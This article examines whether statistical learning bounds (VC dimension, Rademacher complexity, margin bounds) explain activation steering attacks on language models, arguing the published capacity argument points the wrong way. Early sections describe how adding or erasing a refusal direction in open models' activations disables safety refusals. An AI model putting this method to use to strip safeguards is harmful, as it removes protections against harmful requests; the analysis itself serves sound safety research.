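# Do Statistical Learning Bounds Explain Activation Steering Attacks?

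## What are steering attacks, and what do capacity bounds measure?

A steering attack weakens a language model's safety behaviour by changing the numbers that the model computes while it runs. The attacker edits the model's internal state, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to it or removing one direction from it, and leaves the wording of the request unchanged. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) argues that models with wider internal states are easier to attack this way. The argument draws on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule learned from examples works on new cases.

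### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. The models discussed here are transformers, which process every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector, or ordered list of numbers, for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The model computes new activations for every prompt, but its parameters, or weights, are fixed by training and stay the same from one prompt to the next.

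The activations that matter most here are in the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads this sum, does its own computation and adds the result back. Later layers therefore process a vector that someone adds from outside just as they process the output of an earlier layer. The paper also points out that information that a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

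The hidden dimension, D, is the number of coordinates in a residual-stream activation. It is 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-2-7B. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) covers eighteen open models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a D of 4,096 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama with a D of 8,192. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, both have a D of 2,880, so a model can have more parameters without a larger D.

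An activation is a point in a space with D axes. Researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to concepts such as sentiment or refusal.

### Adding a direction and removing one

The basic steering formula is a single addition:

h → h + αv

Here h is an activation at some layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. The remaining layers then work on the shifted activation, and the parameters do not change. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a version of this, called Activation Addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. In one test, they steered GPT-2-XL with a vector for the topic of weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

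The other operation removes a direction. First one shrinks or stretches v to length one, which gives the unit vector v̂, and then one subtracts from each activation whatever part of it lies along v̂:

h → h − (h · v̂) v̂

The dot product h · v̂ measures how far the activation extends in that direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the method, directional ablation, as applying this subtraction at every token position and layer.

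Adding a direction moves every activation by the same amount, while removing it moves each activation by the size of its component along that direction. For example, with D = 2, let h = (5, 10) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that h · v̂ = 3 + 8 = 11. Adding the direction with α = 2 gives (6.2, 11.6). Removing it from h gives (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), whose dot product with v̂ is zero.

Where does v come from? The usual answer is the difference in means. One collects activations from prompts that show a behaviour, b₁ to bₘ, and from contrasting prompts, a₁ to aₙ, and subtracts one average from the other:

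v = (b₁ + … + bₘ)/m − (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) states it in this form, with two separate sets of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used matched pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, with one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The subtraction cancels everything the two prompts share, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise. Turner and colleagues had used a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate".

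A steering vector can also be the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most (their first principal component), or the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. Im and Li (2025) compared these methods with the difference in means in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They proved that, of all single vectors that could be added to every negative activation, the mean of the differences brings those activations closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, it also beat the alternatives on multiple-choice questions for all seven behaviours tested.

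Steering becomes an attack when it targets a direction that safety behaviour depends on. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction made the model stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

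Steering attacks require what security researchers call white-box access. The attacker needs a copy of the model, or control of the software that runs it, to record activations and change them during computation. Someone who can only type prompts into a chat window cannot do either of these things. Teo and colleagues therefore concentrate on open models, because anyone who downloads one can alter its internals.

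People also use the same arithmetic to make models behave better. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for hallucination, the invention of false facts, and tested it on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Unsteered, the model gave the hallucinating answers an average probability of 0.54. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.42, and adding the vector raised it to 0.78. They also found that large multipliers made the model's open-ended writing worse, which limits how strongly anyone can usefully steer it. Turner and colleagues used steering to make text less toxic. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that researchers also build steering vectors from annotated reasoning behaviours, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses steering as a diagnostic tool, with a run at α = 0 as the control. These uses share a formula with attacks and differ from them in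 the choice of v, the sign of α and the purpose.

### Learning from examples

In statistical learning theory, a learner uses a sample of examples to choose a rule. Kandasamy's *Statistical Learning Theory*, written for a university course, describes a setting with an unknown probability distribution P over examples, a training set of N independent draws from P, and a hypothesis class, which is the set of rules the learner may choose from. A loss function scores each rule on each example.

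For activations, an example is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector with D coordinates and y is a label, +1 or −1. Teo and colleagues used a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a prompt expressed a positive or a negative emotion. Their hypothesis class was the set of linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes w · x + b, for some weights w and constant b, and outputs +1 if the result is positive and −1 otherwise. The boundary between the two outputs is a line if D = 2, a plane if D = 3, and a hyperplane if D is larger.

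The training error of a rule is the share of the N training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example from P wrong. The goal is a low true error, but the learner can compute only the training error. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors.

If a learner had only one rule, fixed in advance, its training error would be an unbiased estimate of its true error. Choosing a rule after looking at the data can make the training error misleadingly low. Suppose 1,024 people each write down a guess for ten coin tosses. On average, one of them will get all ten right, but that person is no more likely than the others to guess the next ten correctly. A learner that searches a large class for the rule with the lowest training error may likewise find one that fits the data by luck. A low training error is therefore weaker evidence of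 a low true error when the class is richer.

For a finite class, one can correct for this by counting the rules. There are infinitely many linear classifiers, so theorists need another measure of a class's richness, or capacity. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are two such measures. A capacity bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, computed from either measure.

### VC dimension

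The VC dimension is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the theory from the late 1960s. It measures a class of rules by the labellings they can produce on a set of points, rather than by the number of rules. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

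Lines in the plane can shatter any three points that do not all lie on one line. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the points plus or minus. If all three labels agree, a line with all the points on one side fits the labeling. If one label differs from the other two, a line can separate that point from the others. These two cases cover all eight labelings.

Any four points have some plus/minus labeling that no line can separate. If the points form a four-sided figure with no dent, one such labeling makes one pair of opposite corners plus and the other pair minus. The diagonals cross at a point that lies between the two plus points and between the two minus points, so it would have to be on both sides of a separating line. If instead one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate the labeling that makes the inner point minus and the outer points plus. Similar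 arguments cover four points with three or more in a row. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

The same obstacle appears in any number of dimensions. Any D + 2 points in D dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap (a convex hull is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around the points). No hyperplane can put overlapping regions on opposite sides, so hyperplanes can't produce every labelling of D + 2 points. They can for some sets of D + 1 points, so linear classifiers on D coordinates have VC dimension D + 1, which is 4,097 for activations from Llama-2-7B.

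The class has to shatter only one set of the given size, so it does not matter that lines cannot shatter three points in a row. The VC dimension also differs from the number of adjustable parameters, although the two are close for linear classifiers. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives the example of sine waves on the number line, which have a single adjustable frequency but an infinite VC dimension.

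If a class has a finite VC dimension d, the number of labellings it can produce on N points grows only polynomially once N exceeds d, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new point. With d = 3 and 100 points, the class can produce at most 166,751 of roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings, so luck is a much weaker explanation when one of its rules fits 100 examples.

### Rademacher complexity

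Rademacher complexity measures the capacity to fit noise more directly, and on the data at hand. For a class F of functions and a sample x₁ to x_N, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

Rad(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/N) · (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_N f(x_N)) ]

where each σ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others, and E is the average over all those random signs. (Textbooks write "supremum" for "max", to cover classes in which no single function attains the best value.) In words: throw away the real labels, toss a coin for each example, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the coins. Then repeat this for every possible run of tosses and average the scores. Averaging once more, over samples from P, gives the Rademacher complexity itself.

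For classifiers that answer +1 or −1, the score runs from 0 to 1. A class with only one rule scores 0, because a fixed rule agrees with random coin flips half the time on average, and a class that shatters the sample scores 1. Lines in the plane can exactly match 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's four corners. In the other two, where adjacent corners have opposite labels, the best line gets three corners right, for a score of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Averaging over all 16 labellings gives the class a score of (14 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/16, or about 0.94. A class with only the rules "always plus" and "always minus" scores 0.375 on the same four points.

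The functions in F need not be classifiers. Teo and colleagues use linear functions f(x) = w · x, whose values can be any real number. Doubling every function in the class doubles its complexity, so they keep the complexity finite by requiring the length of w to be at most a constant L.

### The generalisation theorem

The standard theorem ties capacity to error. For each rule in the hypothesis class, define a mistake function that equals 1 on examples the rule gets wrong and 0 on the rest, and let G be the set of these functions. Choose a small probability of failure, δ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every rule in the class satisfies

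true error ≤ training error + 2 Rad(G) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

where Rad(G) is the version averaged over samples. The last term is the confidence term, which covers the chance of an unlucky training set. At 95% confidence it comes to about 0.12 with 100 examples and 0.04 with 1,000, and D does not enter into it.

Mohri's proof starts with the largest gap between true and training error anywhere in the class. Swapping one training example for another can change that gap by at most 1/N, so it rarely strays far from its average, and this gives the confidence term. To bound the average, Mohri replaces the true error with the error on an imaginary second sample of N examples from the same source. Because the samples share a source, exchanging the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other changes nothing on average. Random exchanges amount to random plus and minus signs, which are the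 coin tosses in the bound. Splitting the result into one part for each sample produces the factor of 2.

That factor depends on which functions the theorem is stated for and how Rademacher complexity is defined. The mistake functions have half the Rademacher complexity of the corresponding classifiers, so the same theorem has a factor of 1 when stated for classifiers. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) includes a 2 and an absolute value in its definition of Rademacher complexity, which gives a factor of one half.

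A VC version of the bound replaces the complexity term with √( 2d ln(eN/d) / N ), where d is the VC dimension and N is at least d. Bartlett and Mendelson show that bounds from Rademacher complexity are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better, because they depend on the data as well as on the class.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution P, which the learner does not have to know. A hundred paraphrases of a single question are not a hundred independent examples. New cases must also come from P, because the true error is defined as the error on P. *VC Theory Overview*, an introductory essay on learning theory, explains that this rules out kinds of input that are rare in training but common in use.

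The guarantee also covers every rule in the class at once. It therefore holds however the learner picks a rule, but the penalty has to be large enough for the rule with the worst gap. The VC version also holds for every possible source, since d doesn't depend on P. *VC Theory Overview* calls such results "worst-case bounds", meaning that for some labelling rule and distribution, a learner would need that much data. Rademacher complexity takes the source into account, because it depends on where the examples fall, but it still allows for the worst function in the class.

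## How does the published argument get from capacity to vulnerability?

In a 2025 paper at COLM, a conference on language models, Teo and colleagues first compared models with different hidden dimensions. They then used VC dimension and Rademacher complexity to connect the hidden dimension with steering attacks.

### Emotion in narrow and wide models

Teo and colleagues gave four models prompts describing happy situations, such as a crush asking to spend time together, and unhappy ones, such as someone failing to turn up. They used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 896 activation dimensions (D = 896), GPT-2-XL (D = 1,600), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (D = 3,584) and Llama-2-7B (D = 4,096). They plotted each model's activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. At the third layer, the happy and unhappy prompts overlapped in all four models. At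 the last layer, they formed separate clusters in the two models with more than 3,000 dimensions and still overlapped in the other two.

A two-dimensional chart can hide a separation, though. In the same kind of chart for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, harmful and harmless prompts looked mixed, and they separated only when a third direction was added. The emotion prompts in the small models might also separate with a third direction.

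Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activations, are better evidence because they use all D coordinates. The paper's probes were trained on last-layer activations at the final token of each prompt to predict whether the prompt expressed a positive or negative emotion, then tested on emotions left out of the training set. Accuracy was clearly higher for models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than for models with fewer. The paper gives these accuracies only as a line on a graph and does not list the models.

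Although the paper is about safety, it uses emotion because, the authors explain, some small models have no version trained to refuse harmful requests. They also judged emotion to be about as complex a concept as safety. The paper's one small piece of evidence on safety itself is in an appendix, which describes a half-billion-parameter Qwen chat model as separating safe and harmful prompts less cleanly than larger models such as the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

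These models differed in more than dimension. GPT-2-XL is older than the other three and comes from a different developer, so its training also differed. The two Qwen models belong to one family, but the larger has 14 times as many parameters. Isolating the effect of D would require training models that differ in D and as little else as possible, which the paper does not do.

According to the published argument, a model needs a large enough activation space before it can represent abstract concepts linearly. The paper calls the safety consequence the Paradox of Linear Separability: when developers scale models up to make them more capable, they also make them more vulnerable to steering attacks.

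### The argument in seven steps

A clean separation in wide models doesn't by itself explain why D should matter to an attacker. The published argument relies on capacity for that explanation. In its strongest form, the argument is as follows.

1. In wider models, activations for contrasting prompts separate more cleanly, and linear probes do better on new prompts. The authors observed this for emotion.
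2. Someone who looks for a steering vector is in effect learning a linear classifier for a concept. This is a modelling assumption.
3. Linear classifiers on D coordinates have VC dimension D + 1, so the attacker's hypothesis class is richer in a wider model. This is a standard theorem.
4. For linear functions whose weights have length at most L, the empirical Rademacher complexity on N activations is at most L‖X‖_F / N, where ‖X‖_F measures the overall size of the activations. This is Theorem 1 in the paper, and it is also proved.
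5. If activations are normally distributed, the average complexity is at most a constant times L√(D/N). This is Proposition 1, proved under that assumption.
6. Squeezing activations into fewer dimensions lowers this limit, scatters a concept that used to lie along one direction, and makes linear classifiers less accurate. The lower limit follows from Proposition 1. The authors expect the rest.
7. An effective steering vector is therefore harder to find in a narrow space and easier to find in a wide one. The authors expect this too.

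### The attacker as a learner

The theory starts with attackers who use what the paper calls linear concept erasure. The attacker learns a linear classifier for a concept with two classes, such as harmful and harmless, then removes the classifier's direction from the activations. The paper also counts the attack that adds a difference in means as linear concept erasure.

The difference-in-means vector v defines a linear classifier, even though computing it doesn't involve training one. The classifier projects each activation onto v and places the boundary halfway between the average projections of the two sets. Every steering vector corresponds to a linear classifier in this way, so the class of linear classifiers is a reasonable starting point for a theory.

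Later studies support a connection between separation and steering. In an artificial setting with a known true direction, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that measures of how well two sets of activations separate strongly tracked how closely the recovered direction matched the true one. In real models, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that easily steered behaviours have activations packed tightly around the two averages, with no overlap along the line between them, while the two sets overlap for behaviours that are harder to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored concepts by how linearly a model's output space organises them, and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between this score and the strongest steering effect in five models. It also found concepts that were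 present in a model but did not respond to steering. These studies do not show whether a larger D makes concepts more separable.

### Theorem 1: complexity and the size of the activations

Write the N activations as the rows of a table X with D columns. The Frobenius norm, ‖X‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Since the squared entries in a row add up to that activation's squared length, ‖X‖_F² is the sum of the squared lengths of all N activations. Theorem 1 covers functions f(x) = w · x with weights of length at most L:

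Rad(F) ≤ L‖X‖_F / N

The proof starts from the coin tosses in the definition of Rademacher complexity. For one run of tosses, let s = σ₁x₁ + … + σ_N x_N, the sum of the activations with random signs. A function with weights w scores w · s / N. This score is largest when w points in the same direction as s and has the maximum length L, which gives L‖s‖/N, where ‖s‖ is the length of s. The complexity is therefore exactly L/N times the average length of s.

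The average length of s is at most the square root of its average squared length, so finding the average of ‖s‖² is enough to bound it. Expanding ‖s‖² gives the sum of the activations' squared lengths, plus cross terms of the form σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ). The cross terms average to zero because the independent random signs σᵢ and σⱼ are equally likely to match or differ. The average of ‖s‖² is therefore the sum of the squared lengths, which is ‖X‖_F².

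For two activations of length 5, with L = 1, the theorem gives a limit of √50/2, or about 3.54. If the activations are perpendicular, s has length √50 however the coins land, so the complexity equals the limit. If they are identical, s has length 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. The complexity is then 2.5, about 71% of the limit.

Teo and colleagues took the theorem from *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020). That paper mainly concerns classifiers whose inputs an adversary slightly alters, but this bound is for unaltered data, and it was already known for weights limited by their Euclidean length. A companion note by the same authors, *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020), proves that the complexity is always at least 1/√2 of the upper bound, which is the ratio for the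 two identical activations.

The lower bound makes the argument stronger than it is in the 2025 paper, because an upper bound can rise without the complexity rising. With both bounds, the complexity must scale with the size of the activations, to within a factor of √2.

### Proposition 1: where the Gaussian assumption enters

Theorem 1 does not mention D. To bring it in, the authors assume that activations follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, and they work out the average of ‖X‖_F. Their result is

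average Rad(F) ≤ constant × L√(D/N)

The proposition assumes only that the features are "normally distributed", but the proof uses the standard normal distribution, in which the coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Each of the D coordinates then adds 1 to the average squared length of an activation, for a total of D. ‖X‖_F² therefore averages ND, which introduces D into the bound.

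What the bound needs, however, is the average of ‖X‖_F, and the average of a square root is generally smaller than the square root of the average. The authors' Lemma 2 shows that the difference is tiny here. Put all the entries of X into one long vector with n = ND entries, and let z be the mean of their squares, so that ‖X‖_F = √n · √z. The average of z is 1. The proof traps √z between two simpler expressions:

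1 + (z − 1)/2 − (z − 1)²/2 ≤ √z ≤ 1 + (z − 1)/2

Averaging both sides gives 1 minus half the variance of z on the left and 1 on the right. The published proof uses 1/n for this variance, but the square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, so the correct figure is 2/n, which changes only a constant. With the correct figure, the average of ‖X‖_F lies within 1/√n of √n, which equals √(ND). Substituting this into Theorem 1 gives L√(ND)/N, or L√(D/N).

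For 256 prompts and a D of 4,096, X has 1,048,576 entries. The average of ‖X‖_F is within 0.001 of 1,024, so the limit on complexity is 1,024L/256 = 4L. Either halving D to 2,048 or doubling the number of prompts, N, to 512 lowers the limit to about 2.83L, because the formula depends on D and N only through their ratio.

The upper limit uses only the right-hand half of the inequality, which holds whenever the squared coordinates average 1. Assuming a normal distribution gives the variance of z, which shows that the limit is close to the true average. Comparing two models by D alone also requires their coordinates to be of similar size, because doubling every coordinate doubles the bound.

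### From the bound to the attack

Reducing the dimension lowers the complexity limit in proportion to √D. As a result, according to the paper, a concept that lay along a single direction "is expected to be shattered" over several. (Here "shattered" means broken up, not the sense that defines VC dimension.) A linear classifier would then do worse, and it should be "more difficult to find an effective steering vector" in the smaller space. The appendix proves only Proposition 1, so "expected" and "should" are the right words for these last, unproven steps.

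A small example shows how the expectation could come true. If opposite corners of a square share a label, no line can separate the two classes. If a third coordinate raises the two corners labeled plus above the other two, a plane between them separates the classes perfectly. Removing that coordinate makes linear separation impossible again. But if the data lose a coordinate in which the classes do not differ, a classifier that ignores it works as well as before.

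The bounds don't identify which coordinates matter. Rademacher complexity doesn't depend on the real labels, so L√(D/N) is the same whether the model represents a concept clearly or not at all. The argument therefore relies on the emotion experiments, or others like them, for the claim that wide models represent safety along a direction an attacker can find.

The argument motivated two defences that compress part of a model's computation. After compression and further training, probes for harmful prompts became less accurate in a Llama and a Gemma model, and slightly less accurate in a Qwen model. This fits the expectation that linear classifiers do worse in fewer dimensions, although the extra training may account for some of the drop.

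The capacity argument seems to have attracted little attention since, and there appears to be no published rebuttal or independent test of it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, also reports stronger steering in a space with more dimensions, but attributes this to the distance between class averages relative to the spread within each class.

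Teo and colleagues also never use their complexity bound in a generalisation theorem to bound errors on new prompts. This matters because a hypothesis class with low Rademacher complexity generalises well, which helps a learner (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

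## Does the inequality point the way the argument needs?

Teo and colleagues end their derivation with a limit on complexity, L√(D/N). The generalisation theorem adds a multiple of this limit to the training error to give a guarantee about new prompts. Suppose every assumption holds: the attacker is learning a linear classifier, activations are standard normal, and L is the same for every model. A larger D then makes the attacker's guarantee weaker. To keep √(D/N) constant, N must grow in proportion to D, so the guarantee that 256 prompts give in a model with 896 dimensions requires 1,170 prompts in a model with 4,096. Read literally, the inequality suggests attackers may need more prompts in wider models.

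The published argument requires that when a defender compresses a model's activations, the attacker's classifier carries over to new prompts less reliably. Learning theory usually predicts the opposite. According to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), complexity-based bounds always favour a smaller hypothesis class, so they predict that compression will make the classifier carry over more reliably.

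### Why an upper limit is not enough

The literal reading is weak evidence too, because the true error can be anywhere below an upper bound. Suppose the theorem caps an attacker's error at 30% in a narrow model and 60% in a wide one. Errors of 5% in both models would satisfy the theorem, and so would 25% in the narrow model and 1% in the wide one. The bound therefore can't show whether wide models are easier or harder to attack.

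The last step of the argument, that an effective steering vector is harder to find in a narrow space, needs a lower bound on error. The proof would have to show that any attacker with N prompts makes at least a certain share of errors in the narrow space, and that the same number of prompts allows fewer errors in the wide one. No upper bound on complexity can show this. Textbook lower bounds based on VC dimension rise with D, so they too imply that the wider space is harder to learn in.

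### Does a richer class fit the concept better?

A supporter of the argument could reply that the true error is the training error plus the gap, and that a richer class may lower the training error by more than it raises the gap.

Part of this reply can be proved for compressed activations. Let P be the matrix that compresses an activation x into a shorter vector Px. A linear classifier with weights w on the compressed activation computes w · (Px). This equals (Pᵀw) · x, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped, so some linear classifier on the original activation gives the same answers. If nothing restricts the length of the weight vector, the best linear classifier on the original activations is therefore at least as accurate as the best one on the compressed activations. The proof does not extend to two separately trained models, such as the small Qwen and Llama-2-7B, because neither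 model's activations are a compressed copy of the other's.

The proof also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost in compression. Capacity measures how well a classifier can fit random labels, but its accuracy on a real concept depends on which coordinates carry that concept. Suppose the activations have 1,000 standard normal coordinates and only the first carries the concept. Discarding the other 999 lowers the complexity limit by 97% with no loss of accuracy, while discarding only the first lowers the limit by 0.05% and reduces accuracy to chance.

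### Counting the labellings that a hyperplane can produce

A theorem from the 1960s shows how little a good fit to a few hundred prompts reveals about D. It counts the ways of labelling N points that a hyperplane can separate. The points must be in general position, which means that they line up no more than they have to: no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. For N points with D coordinates, the number of separable labellings is

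2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. People now call this Cover's function-counting theorem, after a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, an earlier report for the US Air Force, credited the result to several previous authors.

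*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the theorem by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points gives at least one separable labelling of the enlarged set. It gives two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that hyperplane can put the point on either side. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that give two equals the count for the old points in D − 1 dimensions. For example, three points in the plane have 8 separable labellings. A line through a fourth point can produce 6 of them, so four points have 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings, which matches the count for the corners of a square.

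When N is at most D + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2ᴺ, the number of possible labellings. An attacker's 256 prompts are well within that limit in 896, 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions. If the activations are in general position, some hyperplane in each of these spaces separates harmful prompts from harmless ones with no training errors. The same is true for each of the roughly 10⁷⁷ other labellings, including random ones. The classifiers' Rademacher complexity on this sample is therefore 1, its maximum, at all three widths. The reply that a richer class fits better doesn't apply here, because the training error can already be zero in the narrowest space.

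D does matter for larger samples. Cover found that a random labelling has an even chance of being separable when there are two points for every adjustable weight, counting the constant as a weight. That is 1,794 prompts for a D of 896 and 8,194 for a D of 4,096. The chance falls sharply around this threshold. In 896 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate 1,600 randomly labelled prompts, but the chance of separating 2,000 is about two in a million. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate either set with certainty. Greater width therefore makes it easier to memorise arbitrary labels, but an attacker looking for a refusal direction is not trying to do that.

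Cover also studied how hyperplanes that separate the training data classify a new point. He called the point ambiguous if some of these hyperplanes put it in one class and others put it in the other. With 256 prompts in 896 or 4,096 dimensions, every new prompt in general position is ambiguous, because a hyperplane can also separate 257 prompts under every labelling. In his 1965 paper, Cover concluded that ambiguity is likely unless the number of training points exceeds the capacity of two points per weight.

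Attackers nevertheless need far fewer examples than that to find directions that work on new prompts. Cover's 1964 report identifies two things the calculation leaves out: points may cluster by category, and a learner may place its hyperplane in the middle of the region between them. A difference in means, with its boundary halfway between two averages, benefits from both.

The count assumes that the points are in general position, and real activations may violate this assumption by lying close to a lower-dimensional space. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) extends the count to such data. If the points lie exactly in a flat k-dimensional space, the count depends on k rather than D.

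### Bounds that use the margin instead of the dimension

Theorists have a standard explanation for why linear classifiers can generalise in spaces with far more dimensions than examples. It uses the margin, the distance between the dividing plane and the nearest examples. Mohri, in *Support Vector Machines*, notes that the VC bound is uninformative when the dimension is much larger than the sample, although classifiers chosen for their large margins have done very well in such spaces. For linear classifiers with weights of length one and no constant, a second bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

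true error ≤ margin error + 2R/(ρ√N) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

R is the greatest length of any activation, ρ is a margin chosen in advance, and the margin error is the share of training examples that are on the wrong side of the plane or within ρ of it. The bound depends on the ratio R/ρ but not on D. If R is 10 and ρ is 2, about 20,000 examples bring the last two terms down to 0.1 at 95% confidence, whether the activations have 100 coordinates or 100,000.

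This bound and Proposition 1 are derived the same way. If no activation is longer than R, then ‖X‖_F is at most R√N, and Theorem 1 limits the complexity to LR/√N. Proposition 1 replaces R with √D, the typical length of a standard normal vector. So D appears in the published bound only because √D is used as the size of the activations.

Requiring a margin also lowers the VC dimension. Mohri proves that hyperplanes through the origin that stay at least ρ away from every point can shatter at most (R/ρ)² points. Like Theorem 1, the proof uses the sum s of the points with random signs. If such hyperplanes can produce every labelling of d points, then s must be at least dρ long for every choice of signs. But the average length of s is at most R√d, so dρ ≤ R√d, and d is at most (R/ρ)². With a radius R of 10 and a margin ρ of 2, the limit is 25 points, even in a space where unrestricted hyperplanes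 can shatter 4,097.

The margin bound could support the published conclusion better than capacity does. If wider models separate harmful from harmless prompts with a larger margin relative to the size of their activations, then attackers on wider models get a stronger guarantee from the same number of prompts. Mohri similarly treats the bound as a reason to look for a large-margin hyperplane in a higher-dimensional space in ordinary classification. But under the standard normal assumption, the typical length of an activation rises from about 30 to 64 as D goes from 896 to 4,096, so the margin must more than double just to leave the guarantee unchanged. Whether it does depends on the trained models and can't be determined from a formula in D and N.

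The margin theory of linear classifiers is now nearly complete. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves an upper bound on the error that matches a 2020 lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues up to constant factors. When every training example is classified correctly with at least the required margin, the new bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the simpler bound. The new bound doesn't contain D either.

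Their proof also gives a reason to doubt that compression scatters a concept over several directions. Following Grønlund and colleagues, they compress the data with a random projection into a number of dimensions that depends on the margin and the sample but not on D. For most points, the compression changes the margin by no more than half of its required size. A concept with a wide margin should therefore mostly survive random compression if enough dimensions remain. One of the two defences from Teo and colleagues uses a fast version of such a projection, chosen partly because it approximately preserves distances. Teo and colleagues apply it to an intermediate calculation inside each layer and then train the model further, so the proof doesn't predict how well the defence works. But the proof does make it hard to attribute the loss of linear structure to random compression alone.

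### What the textbook bounds require

Mohri gives upper and lower bounds with explicit constants, so we can calculate how many examples they require at Llama-2-7B's VC dimension of 4,097. For an upper bound, making the VC term and the confidence term sum to 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about seven million examples. An older version of the bound, with larger constants, gives 35 million.

The lower bounds are much smaller. One applies when some classifier in the class makes no errors, and reaching an error of at most ε can then take (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. The other doesn't require such a classifier, and getting within ε of the best classifier's error can take d/(320ε²) examples. At ε = 0.1, both come to about 1,280 examples.

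| Examples needed for an error or gap of 0.1 | D = 896 | D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bounds | 280 | 1,280 |
| Common upper bound | 1.5 million | 7.0 million |
| Older upper bound | 7.7 million | 35 million |

All of these numbers rise with D. The lower bounds could support a claim that something is harder to find, and they imply that the concept is harder to learn in the wider space. The range is also wide, since for a D of 4,096 the common upper bound is more than 5,000 times the lower bounds. Turner and colleagues, meanwhile, steered GPT-2-XL with a vector from a single pair of prompts.

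One pair does not contradict a lower bound of this kind, because the bound concerns the worst case. *Complexity theory based lower bounds*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the proofs find a bad distribution for whatever algorithm the learner uses. When D is 4,096, the construction starts with 4,097 points that hyperplanes can shatter. One point has a probability of 0.2, and the other 4,096 share the remaining 0.8 equally. A coin toss then decides each label. A learner with 1,280 examples sees at most 1,280 of the rarer points, and their labels carry no information about the rest. It can only guess the remaining labels, so on average it gets more than a quarter of new examples wrong. Since that is the average over all labellings, at least one labelling must give an error rate at least that high.

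For an attacker, this would be like facing a model in which learning that one request is harmful doesn't help locate any other harmful request. Trained models are unlikely to be like that, since a model that refuses whole categories of request must compute something those requests share. The theorem proves that a hard distribution exists, but it doesn't establish whether a given model's activations resemble it. *VC Theory Overview* points out more generally that a learner gains nothing from a built-in preference for some labelling rules over others if an adversary may pick both the rule and the distribution. On ordinary problems, such a preference can greatly reduce the data needed.

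### The wider dispute over uniform bounds

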